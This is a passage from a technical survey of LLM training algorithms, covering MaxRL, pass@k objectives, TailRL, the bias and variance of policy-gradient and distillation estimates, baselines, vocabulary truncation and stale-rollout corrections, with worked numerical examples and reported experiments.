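Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, classify training methods by whether the distribution that the model fits depends on the model itself. In fine-tuning it is the dataset, which stays the same throughout. In reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 it is the *success-conditioned distribution*, the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses and rescaled to sum to one:

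$$\pi_\theta^+(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(x)}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $p_\theta(x)$ is the *pass rate*, the probability that a sampled response is correct.

Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the verifier accepts both B and C. The target is then two-thirds B and one-third C. If a batch contains unusually many C's, the update might change the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, making the next target half B and half C. Because B and C receive the same reward, later training does not tend to restore the old ratio. In fine-tuning, later batches come from the same dataset and so correct for an unusual batch.

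Huang and colleagues isolate this effect by giving every rollout a reward of 1, which leaves only the random movement from finite batches. If two responses each have probability 0.5 and a batch is equally likely to shift them to 0.6 and 0.4 or to 0.4 and 0.6, their average probabilities stay the same. But the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove that entropy falls on average under such training, provided it is a concave function of the parameters along each update. The proof also covers a reward of −1 for every rollout, even though this penalises common responses most often. With this reward, they observed the rare but pronounced drops in entropy that the theory predicts.

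They also propose penalizing the drift of the success-conditioned distribution from that of a reference model. In experiments with the open model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this penalty preserved variety among correct responses and allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

### The gradient of the log pass rate

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, treat the model's reasoning as a hidden variable and the correct final answer as the observed data. The likelihood of that observation is the pass rate. Its logarithm has the gradient

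$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}{p_\theta(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta^+}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first step takes the derivative of a logarithm, and the second substitutes the REINFORCE gradient. Dividing by the pass rate then turns an average over all responses, with failures counted as zero, into the average score of the model's correct responses, each with a weight of 1. This is the gradient for fine-tuning on samples from $\pi_\theta^+$. Tajwar and colleagues call the method built on this gradient MaxRL.

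This establishes the broader claim for one objective. The target $\pi_\theta^+$ moves during training, but the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over prompts is a fixed function of the parameters, and exact MaxRL follows its gradient at every step. Larger steps on a frozen target are also safe in principle. If $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters when the trainer froze the target, then

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_t}^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi_{\theta_t}^+),$$

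where $H$ is entropy and the two sides are equal at $\theta = \theta_t$. Any increase in the frozen likelihood therefore raises the log pass rate by at least as much. This is the logic of expectation-maximisation, which Dayan and Hinton had applied to reinforcement learning in 1997.

Song and colleagues describe a MaxRL update as a likelihood fit to a target held constant during differentiation. Holding the target constant matters because the loss $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta^+}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ equals $-\log p_\theta(x) + H(\pi_\theta^+)$. With a stop-gradient on the target, the loss has the same gradient as $-\log p_\theta(x)$. Without the stop-gradient, minimising the loss would also reduce the entropy $H(\pi_\theta^+)$, and so favour a model that always gives the same correct response.

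Davis and Recht derive the same gradient but question its interpretation. They argue that the log pass rate is a natural maximum-likelihood objective only if each question has a single correct answer. If the reasoning is treated as a hidden variable, this objection does not apply to a mathematics problem with one reference answer, because the pass rate sums over all the ways of reasoning to that answer. But a programming task may have many acceptable programs. The only "observation" is then that some program passed, and the objective does not specify how to divide probability among the acceptable ones.

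### How much each prompt counts

Multiplying the last equation by the pass rate gives the REINFORCE gradient, $p_\theta(x)$ times the average score over successes. For a single prompt, REINFORCE and MaxRL therefore fit the same target, and their gradients point in the same direction. They differ in how much weight they give each prompt. Song and colleagues describe this difference with an *effective prompt distribution*. If prompts appear with probability $\rho(x)$, MaxRL leaves that distribution unchanged, while REINFORCE trains as if they appeared in proportion to $\rho(x)\,p_\theta(x)$, which gives more weight to prompts the model already solves.

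Suppose a trainer samples $N$ responses to a prompt and $K$ are correct. Both methods add up the scores of the correct responses, but REINFORCE divides the sum by $N$ and MaxRL divides it by $K$. If only one of eight responses is correct, REINFORCE multiplies its score by 1/8 and MaxRL multiplies it by 1. If no response is correct, neither method makes an update. The chance of at least one correct response is $1-(1-p)^N$, and when there is at least one, the average score of the correct responses is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$. The expected MaxRL update is therefore that gradient multiplied by $1-(1-p)^N$.

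The table gives the multiplier on the average score of successful responses for two prompts, with pass rates $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.05$. For GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, the multiplier approaches $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ as the group size grows.

| Method | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |
| GRPO, large group | 1.00 | 0.23 | 4.4 to 1 |
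| MaxRL, 8 samples | 0.996 | 0.337 | 3.0 to 1 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | 1.000 | 0.560 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Exact MaxRL | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

If the two prompts are equally common, REINFORCE places 91 per cent of its effective prompt distribution on the easier one, MaxRL with eight samples places 75 per cent, and exact MaxRL places 50 per cent. The multipliers do not alone determine the size of the updates, because the average score vector can be longer for one prompt than for another.

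### The connection to pass@k

Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent responses is correct, $1-(1-p)^k$. Tajwar and colleagues expand the logarithm as a series, $\log p = -\sum_{k \ge 1}(1-p)^k/k$, and differentiate it term by term:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k(x).$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term, pass@1. MaxRL with $N$ samples gives an unbiased estimate of the first $N$ terms. The $k$-th term contributes $(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$, so at a pass rate of 0.5 the coefficients of $\nabla_\theta p$ are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. They sum to 2, and the first eight terms supply 1.99 of that. At a pass rate of 0.05 the sum is 20, and the first eight terms supply only 6.7. More samples only reduce the noise in REINFORCE's estimate of a fixed gradient, but with MaxRL they also bring the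 objective closer to the log pass rate, mostly on hard prompts.

### Other functions of the pass rate

Davis and Recht show that several algorithms maximise the average of an increasing function of the pass rate, and that the choice of weights determines the function. It is the pass rate for REINFORCE, the logarithm of the pass rate for rejection sampling that continues until it has a set number of correct responses, and the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate for GRPO in an idealised limit. On a single question these objectives are equivalent, since raising one raises the others. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would reach the same optimum under all of them. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to the plain pass rate, and compare the debate to one over which loss function is best for classification. The function can still affect which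 questions the model improves on first, and which it improves on at all if training stops early or the model cannot solve everything.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, puts REINFORCE and MaxRL in a continuous family by multiplying $\nabla_\theta p$ by $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives REINFORCE, setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard prompts still more. Zheng derives an unbiased finite-sample version that multiplies the average successful score by a factor that depends on the number of successes, $K$. With one success in eight samples, the factor is 0.125 for $\gamma = 0$, 0.39 for $\gamma = 0.5$, 1 for $\gamma = 1$ and 4.5 for $\gamma = 2$. With eight successes it is 1 in every case. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 thus amplify noise, because they give the largest factor to groups whose average is taken over the fewest correct responses.

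A higher $\gamma$ also makes updates longer, so at equal learning rates an objective can look better only because it takes larger steps. After correcting for step length, Zheng finds that the best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and the noise in the estimate. Maximum likelihood is therefore not always the best choice. The argument is analytical and uses a stylised example rather than training runs.

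### Negative weights

The weights so far, $1/K$ for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, are never negative. To reduce variance, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the average score of all $N$ responses, which changes the weights to $1/K - 1/N$ for correct responses and $-1/N$ for wrong ones. With two correct responses out of eight, the weights are +0.375 and −0.125. The expected update stays the same because the subtracted term has mean zero.

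Their implementation differs slightly from this. It skips any group without a correct response, so it subtracts the average score only in groups that have one, and in those groups the average score no longer has mean zero. They prove that the expected update then corresponds to $N-1$ terms of the pass@k series. With eight samples, the ratio for the two prompts in the table becomes 3.3 to 1 instead of 3.0 to 1.

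If the weights are non-negative, rescaling them to sum to one gives a probability distribution over the sampled responses. A sufficiently flexible model can match this distribution, and the weighted likelihood is highest when it does. Negative weights can't be probabilities, so a loss that includes them may have no minimum. A negative weight lowers the probability of a sampled response but doesn't determine which other responses become more likely.

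Take again the model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but let the verifier accept only B. Without a baseline, the frozen loss is $-0.2\log \pi_\theta(B)$, which reaches its minimum when B has probability 1. With a baseline of 0.2, it is

$$-0.16\log\pi_\theta(B) + 0.14\log\pi_\theta(A) + 0.02\log\pi_\theta(C),$$

which falls without limit as the probability of A or C approaches zero. At the current parameters both losses give the logits of A, B and C the same update as before, −0.14, 0.16 and −0.02. Now suppose the trainer keeps the same rollouts until the probabilities reach 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Without the baseline, the update has shrunk to −0.02, 0.04 and −0.02. With the baseline it is still −0.14, 0.16 and −0.02, because the three weights sum to zero and the loss is then linear in the logits. It continues to push A down seven times as hard as the loss without a baseline.

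The equivalence between the two losses therefore requires fresh rollouts. Song and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If rewards have a lower bound, adding a large enough constant makes them all nonnegative without changing the expected on-policy update. Negative weights therefore do not rule out a likelihood interpretation of that update. When the rollouts come from an earlier copy of the model, adding the constant can change the update, because the gradients of their log-probabilities under the current model need not average to zero.

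### Experiments with MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also compute the exact likelihood. They trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on labelled photographs from ImageNet and gave a reward of 1 when a sampled class matched the label. The initial pass rate was about 0.1 per cent. REINFORCE with a baseline made almost no progress, even with many samples. MaxRL improved as the number of samples grew, and approached the results of ordinary supervised training at 1,024 or more samples per image. They tried eight learning rates, so a poorly chosen one is unlikely to explain the difference. They caution that REINFORCE may have failed because the network started from scratch.

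The second experiment used a transformer with about three million parameters and a million distinct mazes. Each method ran for 9,000 reinforcement-learning steps after brief supervised training. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the other responses in its group. MaxRL with four rollouts per maze outperformed RLOO with 128 at every $k$ tested, and with 16 rollouts it outperformed GRPO with 128. In a separate comparison with 20,000 steps and smaller batches, MaxRL solved 84.4 per cent of mazes in one attempt and 94.3 per cent within 256, against 39.6 and 43.0 per cent for GRPO. PKPO, which optimises pass@k for one chosen $k$, solved 74.5 and 77.9 per cent. All the maze runs used one learning rate, so differences in step size could account for part of these gaps.

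One experiment tested repeated training on limited data by training SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, for up to 50 passes over the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about ten passes, and their pass@k then fell sharply. MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook them at about 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the starting model's for much of the run.

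The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO in single-attempt accuracy. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL for the same coverage. These runs compared MaxRL with GRPO rather than plain REINFORCE. Song and colleagues compared MaxRL with REINFORCE in six settings that also mixed in static data. MaxRL had higher mathematics pass@32 in all six, but higher single-attempt accuracy in only two.

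### Graded rewards

MaxRL requires rewards of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold $\tau$ as a separate pass mark. Expected reward is the average, over all thresholds, of the probability of exceeding the threshold. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that probability instead:

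$$J_{\text{Tail}}(\theta; x) = \int_0^1 \log \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y) > \tau\big)\,d\tau.$$

TailRL's gradient is the same series as MaxRL's, with the expected best reward among $k$ samples in place of pass@k. When rewards are 0 or 1, every threshold separates the same successes from the same failures, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL. Song and colleagues show that a TailRL update fits the average, over thresholds, of the model's distribution over responses that exceed each threshold.

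To compute the weights from a group of rollouts, the trainer divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. Three of them share the credit for thresholds below 0.2, which gives each about 0.067. The best rollout alone receives the remaining 0.8, so its total is 0.867, or 13 times the weight of each rollout that earned 0.2. Under REINFORCE it would have 5 times their weight, the same as the ratio of rewards.

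This emphasis matters when a mediocre response is easy to find and a very good one is rare. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs, with a reward equal to the speedup if the new program passed all tests and zero otherwise. Before training, 74.4 per cent of its rewrites were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. More than 98 per cent of their programs were correct, but their average reward was just below 1, the reward for an unchanged program. The model trained with TailRL produced fewer correct programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. On held-out problems, its best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the input on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO.

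TailRL's advantage was smaller when good responses were already common. In a maze task with partial credit for progress, TailRL learned reliably even from starting models that found a shortest path only once in 10,000 attempts, while GRPO and RLOO did not, but the differences narrowed as the initial success rate rose. On a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar single-attempt accuracy with both a three-billion- and a seven-billion-parameter model. However, TailRL needed just eight attempts with the smaller model and four with the larger to match RLOO's coverage at 1,024 attempts.

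## Bias and variance of the gradient estimates

The derivations so far concern average updates, but in practice a trainer estimates each update from a finite batch. If $\hat g_n$ averages $n$ independent samples, its expected squared error for an objective $J$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_n - \nabla_\theta J\|^2 = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{\text{variance of one sample}}{n}.$$

The table lists what each method estimates correctly, assuming fresh rollouts wherever the model supplies the contexts.

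| Method | Unbiased for | Generally biased for | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Likelihood of the dataset | Expected reward | Which examples enter the batch |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Likelihood of the accepted responses | Expected reward | Which responses the model samples |
| REINFORCE | Expected reward | Likelihood of a fixed dataset | Sampled rollouts, with one reward for all tokens |
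| Forward KL on the teacher's responses | Forward KL over whole responses | Expected reward | The teacher's sampled tokens |
| Reverse KL, token-level | Sum of token-level reverse KLs, contexts held fixed | Reverse KL over whole responses; expected reward | The student's sampled tokens |
| Reverse KL, sequence-level | Reverse KL over whole responses | Expected reward | The student's sampled tokens and all later log-ratios |
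| DPO | DPO's loss on the stored pairs | Expected reward | Which pairs enter the batch |

In the example with answers A, B and C, fine-tuning on B gives the logit of B an update of 0.8, while the gradient of expected reward is 0.16. As an estimate of that gradient, fine-tuning has a bias of 0.64 and a squared error of 0.41, however many copies of the demonstration the trainer uses. A smaller learning rate would remove the bias on one prompt but not on all of them, because the update has to be scaled by the pass rate, which differs between prompts. If the demonstrator had written A, the update to the logit of B would have the wrong sign at any learning rate.

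### The noise in one sampled token

As before, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the verifier rewards only B. The score for the logit of B is 0.8 if the label is B and −0.2 otherwise. The estimate from one sample is the score times the weight, and its variance is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For REINFORCE without a baseline, the variance is $0.2 \times 0.8^2 - 0.16^2 = 0.128 - 0.026 = 0.102$.

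| Estimate for the logit of B | Values, with probabilities in brackets | Mean | Mean square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.8 (0.2), 0 (0.8) | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.102 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 0.2 | 0.64 (0.2), 0.04 (0.8) | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.058 |
| Label sampled from the teacher | 0.8 (0.8), −0.2 (0.2) | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| Reverse KL, sampled token | 0.389 (0.7), 1.109 (0.2), 0 (0.1) | 0.494 | 0.352 | 0.108 |
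| Reverse KL, whole vocabulary | 0.494 (1) | 0.494 | 0.244 | 0 |

Sampling the label from the teacher gives the update with the largest variance, but also the largest mean. The standard deviation is 2 times the mean for REINFORCE, 1.5 times with the baseline, and about two-thirds of the mean for both distillation estimates that sample a token. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the mean requires averaging 400 samples for REINFORCE, 225 with the baseline, and about 44 for each of the two distillation estimates. Summing over the whole vocabulary removes the noise from sampling the label, but not the noise from sampling the contexts.

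### Baselines as control variates

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that a statistician subtracts from an estimate to cancel some of its noise. In policy gradients, this quantity is a constant times the score, whose average is zero. For a baseline $b$ and the score $s$ of a single parameter, the mean square of $(R-b)s$ is a quadratic function of $b$, with its minimum at

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

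For the logit of B this gives $0.128/0.16 = 0.8$. With that baseline, a sampled B contributes $0.2 \times 0.8$ and any other token contributes $-0.8 \times -0.2$. Both equal 0.16, so the gradient estimate for this logit has zero variance. However, all parameters normally share one baseline. The total variance over the three logits is 0.182 without a baseline, 0.110 with the average reward of 0.2, and 0.069 with the best single value, about 0.50. The average reward is thus a convenient approximation to the best baseline.

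The effect of using the average reward as a baseline depends on the pass rate. If the correct answer is a single token with probability $p$, the variance of the gradient estimate for its logit is $p(1-p)^3$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with a baseline of $p$. The baseline removes all the variance at $p = 0.5$, 44 per cent at 0.2 and only 0.4 per cent at 0.002. At 0.002, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the mean takes about 50,000 samples with or without the baseline. Above a pass rate of two-thirds, the baseline increases the variance for this logit, from 0.0009 to 0.058 at $p = 0.9$.

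In on-policy distillation, the log-ratio of the sampled token replaces the reward. Its average under the student is minus the reverse KL in that context, and *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this average as the baseline. It can be computed from the student's and teacher's probabilities, without extra rollouts or a separate network. The paper estimates that the baseline reduces the variance by the squared KL times the mean squared length of the score, assuming that the log-ratio is nearly uncorrelated with that squared length.

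The assumption is exactly true when the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the baseline cuts the variance for each logit from 0.172 to zero. The assumption fails in the three-answer example, where the reverse KL is 1.08 and the baseline changes the weights of A, B and C from −1.95, 1.39 and 0 to −0.86, 2.47 and 1.08. The variance for the logit of B rises from 0.108 to 0.563 because B is an unlikely token with a long score vector and its weight nearly doubles. The best single baseline for all three logits is +0.27, rather than the −1.08 used here.

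In practice, when Oh and colleagues distilled Qwen3-1.7B into its own base model, versions of the baseline cut gradient variance by 45 to 74 per cent, averaged over the run. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 33.1 per cent with the baseline, compared with 29.8 for ordinary on-policy distillation and 33.0 for the whole-vocabulary method. The baseline improved accuracy in all seven teacher–student pairs they tried. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's average from 12.3 to 11.6 per cent, while the version with the baseline raised it to 13.8. These runs used responses of at most 2,048 tokens, so they do not show how well the baseline works on much longer ones.

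### Token-level and sequence-level distillation

Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio $\log p(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$ and $s_t$ the score of the token at position $t$. Applying REINFORCE to whole responses, with the sum of the log-ratios as the reward, gives the sequence-level estimate, which splits into three parts:

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\Big) = \underbrace{\sum_t\sum_{k<t}\ell_k s_t}_{\text{earlier}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \ell_t s_t}_{\text{same token}} + \underbrace{\sum_t\sum_{k>t}\ell_k s_t}_{\text{later}}.$$

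Dropping the earlier log-ratios leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged, because they are already fixed when the student samples token $t$ and $s_t$ averages to zero in any context. The later log-ratios depend on which token the student chose, so dropping them changes the average. The usual token-level estimate keeps only the middle sum, so its bias for the sequence objective is minus the average of the last sum, which contains the later log-ratios.

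This bias can reverse an update. Suppose the choice between A, B and C is the first token of a response. After A or C, the student continues exactly as the teacher would, but after B its continuations diverge from the teacher's by a total of 4 nats on average. The later terms contribute $0.2 \times (-4) \times 0.8 = -0.64$ to the gradient for the logit of B, so the sequence-level gradient is −0.15 instead of 0.49. The token-level update raises B because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The sequence-level update also accounts for the student's poor continuations after B, and therefore lowers it. Token-level training still corrects the student in the contexts that follow B, which shrinks the omitted term. If the student matches the teacher everywhere, every log-ratio is zero and the bias disappears.

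The reason to accept this bias is lower variance. Fu and colleagues assume that no log-ratio exceeds $B_r$ in size and no score exceeds $B_s$ in length. The token-level estimate is then a sum of $T$ terms, each of length at most $B_r B_s$, so its variance is at most $T^2 B_r^2 B_s^2$. The sequence-level estimate is a product of two sums of $T$ terms, so its length is at most $T^2 B_r B_s$ and its variance is at most $T^4 B_r^2 B_s^2$. Doubling the response length multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16.

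These are worst cases. If tokens were independent and a baseline removed the average log-ratio, the two variances would grow only as $T$ and $T^2$.

Fu and colleagues also define a family of estimates between the two, which weights the log-ratio $j$ tokens later by $\gamma^j$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the token-level estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the sequence-level estimate without the log-ratios of earlier tokens. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the log-ratio 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.37.

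They tested five values of $\gamma$ on a toy problem. A student network with about 4,000 parameters learned from two teachers to move a point along a line, left in one task and right in the other. In several runs, gradient variance with $\gamma$ at 0.75 or 1 stayed ten to several thousand times higher than at smaller values. With $\gamma = 0$ the student consistently moved toward the targets, while with $\gamma = 1$ it often settled in the wrong region. The experiment supports the direction of the argument, but it does not establish the best $\gamma$ for a language model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) proposes estimating the advantage from later log-ratios with a value function, but offers this as a hypothesis to test.

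### Truncating the vocabulary

Summing over the vocabulary removes label noise, but it requires a gradient through every token at every position, and Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. Comparing student and teacher only on the $k$ most likely tokens, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to sum to one, takes less compute but introduces bias. In the three-answer example, keeping only A and B changes the updates from −0.60, 0.49 and 0.11 to −0.58, 0.58 and 0.

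Without rescaling, the student can reduce the truncated sum by moving probability to the excluded tokens. If the teacher gives A and B a combined probability of 0.9, the unscaled sum is smallest when the student gives them only $0.9/e$, or about 0.33, and gives the other two-thirds to C. Fu and colleagues found that training without rescaling quickly collapsed.

Oh and colleagues point out that the same truncated KL causes no bias when used as a baseline. It then depends only on the context, so the term it adds to the update averages zero even when the approximation is poor. They found that truncating the loss to the student's 20 most likely tokens raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points in their main setting, while using the same 20 tokens for a baseline raised it by 3.2. At four billion parameters, the baseline methods took up to 57.7 per cent less time per step than the whole-vocabulary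 loss.

Fu and colleagues had more success with a truncated loss, using the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. In one mathematics setting it averaged 41.7 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 36.4 for the ordinary method and 40.7 for the ordinary method with masking of special tokens that the two models handle differently. The truncated method also sampled rollouts more conservatively. With the same sampling for both methods, it raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 21.6 to 23.6 per cent.

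Two versions with a correction for the excluded tokens, designed to make the estimate unbiased, averaged 41.2 and 38.1 per cent, no better than the biased version. When training alternated between mathematics and a household-task simulator, the biased version scored 41.7 on mathematics and the corrected ones 36.2 and 33.7. Removing bias relative to the token-level KL evidently did not guarantee a better student.

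Another common estimator is half the squared log-ratio of the sampled token. It averages 1.52 in the three-answer example, well above the true reverse KL of 1.08. But its gradient is the log-ratio times the score, which is unbiased in a fixed context, as Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*. They also show that the absolute changes to the logits add up to $2\,|\ell_t|\,(1-\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t))$. For the same log-ratio, updates are therefore larger for tokens with lower probability under the student. In their rollouts, the 10 per cent of tokens with the largest log-ratios accounted for about 75 per cent of the total.

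Shao and colleagues amplified these updates further, by up to a factor of two for the least likely tokens. Because this factor depends on the sampled token, it changes the average update. In the three-answer example, the expected change to the logit of B would rise from 0.49 to 0.75. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 39.4 to 43.1 per cent, but with a four-billion-parameter student, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 17.1 to 14.2 per cent.

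### Stale rollouts and clipping

Generating rollouts is expensive, so trainers often make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the rollouts come from an older model. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. For an update at position $t$ that also accounts for the preceding context, the ratio is

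$$W_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid c_j)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid c_j)}.$$

The correction is exact if the old model gives every relevant response some probability, but the product becomes very noisy as responses get longer. Suppose each token contributes an independent factor of 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The product's mean stays at 1, but its variance after $t$ tokens is $1.01^t - 1$, which is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, a typical product is around 0.007, and a few rare responses with very large weights keep the mean at 1.

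Capping the weight reduces the variance but adds bias. Suppose the old model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so that a stored B now needs a weight of 2. The REINFORCE estimate for B's logit is 1.6 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which has the correct mean of 0.16 and a variance of 0.230. With a cap of 1.2, the estimate is 0.96 with probability 0.1, which has a mean of 0.096 and a variance of 0.083. The cap gives a smaller squared error with fewer than 36 samples and a larger one with more, because averaging reduces the variance but not the bias of −0.064. PPO's rule sets a token's weight to zero once its ratio passes the limit, so it would ignore the stored B. The estimate would then always be 0, with no variance and a bias of −0.16.

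Correcting each token only by its own ratio avoids the long product but leaves the contexts distributed as the old model produced them. *REVO* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the label mismatch and the context mismatch separately. Because a teacher can score any token in a stored context, the method samples new next tokens from the current student, which removes the label mismatch without a ratio. For the preceding tokens, it replaces the product with its geometric mean and caps the result. A product of 0.007 over 1,000 tokens becomes a weight of about 0.995, which is stable but corrects very little of the context mismatch.

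Their method also gives more weight to contexts where the log-ratio varies more between candidate tokens. Over 1,280 stored contexts, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the gradient estimate's *signal-to-noise ratio* $\Gamma$, which is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the estimate's variance. They prove that, under a smoothness bound, the best step is proportional to $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. In the three-answer example, $\Gamma$ is about 3.3 with one sample, so the best step is 77 per cent of the noise-free one. With 50 rounds of rollouts, the complete method matched or exceeded ordinary on-policy distillation with 200 rounds across three student-teacher pairs.

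### Distillation from near and distant teachers

Huang and colleagues compare the noise of on-policy distillation with that of fine-tuning on a teacher's sampled responses. When the student equals the teacher, the average update is zero for both methods. In on-policy distillation, every sampled log-ratio is also zero, so no sample changes the student. In fine-tuning, each sampled response still has a weight of 1 and moves the student in a random direction. For example, if both models give responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance of the gradient for the logit of B is zero for distillation and 0.16 for fine-tuning. Variance changes continuously with the parameters, so distillation is also less noisy when the student is close enough to the teacher.

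When the teacher is far from the student, the order can reverse, so that on-policy distillation has the higher variance. If the teacher gives probability $\epsilon$ to an output the student often produces, the variance of on-policy distillation grows as $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$, while that of fine-tuning has a fixed limit. Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of one in a million and divides the rest between B and C in a ratio of eight to one. The variance for the logit of B is then 0.86 for sampled reverse KL and 0.10 for a label from the teacher. The average update is also larger for reverse KL, at 2.12 compared with 0.69, so both methods have a standard deviation a little under half the mean, and reverse KL is much noisier only in absolute terms. Absolute noise still matters in training, because all contexts in a batch share a learning rate and one such context can outweigh many others.

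Huang and colleagues tested this with one random seed per setting. The nearby teachers were copies of the student trained with GRPO for 50, 100 or 200 steps. The distant teacher was JustRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. They averaged scores over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | Fine-tuned | On-policy distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
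| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Itself after 50 steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Itself after 100 steps | 8.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Itself after 200 steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

The first three differences agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence because each is a point or less and comes from single runs. The failure in the last row is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, but gradient noise is only one possible cause. The teacher's judgements may also have been unreliable in contexts it would rarely produce itself.

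### How repeated noise reduces variety

Huang and colleagues prove that a model loses entropy on average when it repeatedly trains on its own samples, and they give a lower bound on the rate. With learning rate $\eta$ and $m$ samples per step, the expected drop in entropy per step is at least proportional to $\eta^2/m$. Doubling the batch size halves this bound. Halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter, so the bound on the total drop is halved if the run takes twice as many steps.

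A baseline that reduces the noise should therefore also slow the loss of variety. In their reinforcement-learning runs, models trained with advantages instead of raw rewards lost less entropy and reached similar rewards on the training problems.

Falling entropy does not always mean that correct responses are becoming less varied. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, the entropy of the model's responses is

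$$H(\pi_\theta) = h(p) + p\,H(\pi_\theta^+) + (1-p)\,H(\pi_\theta^-),$$

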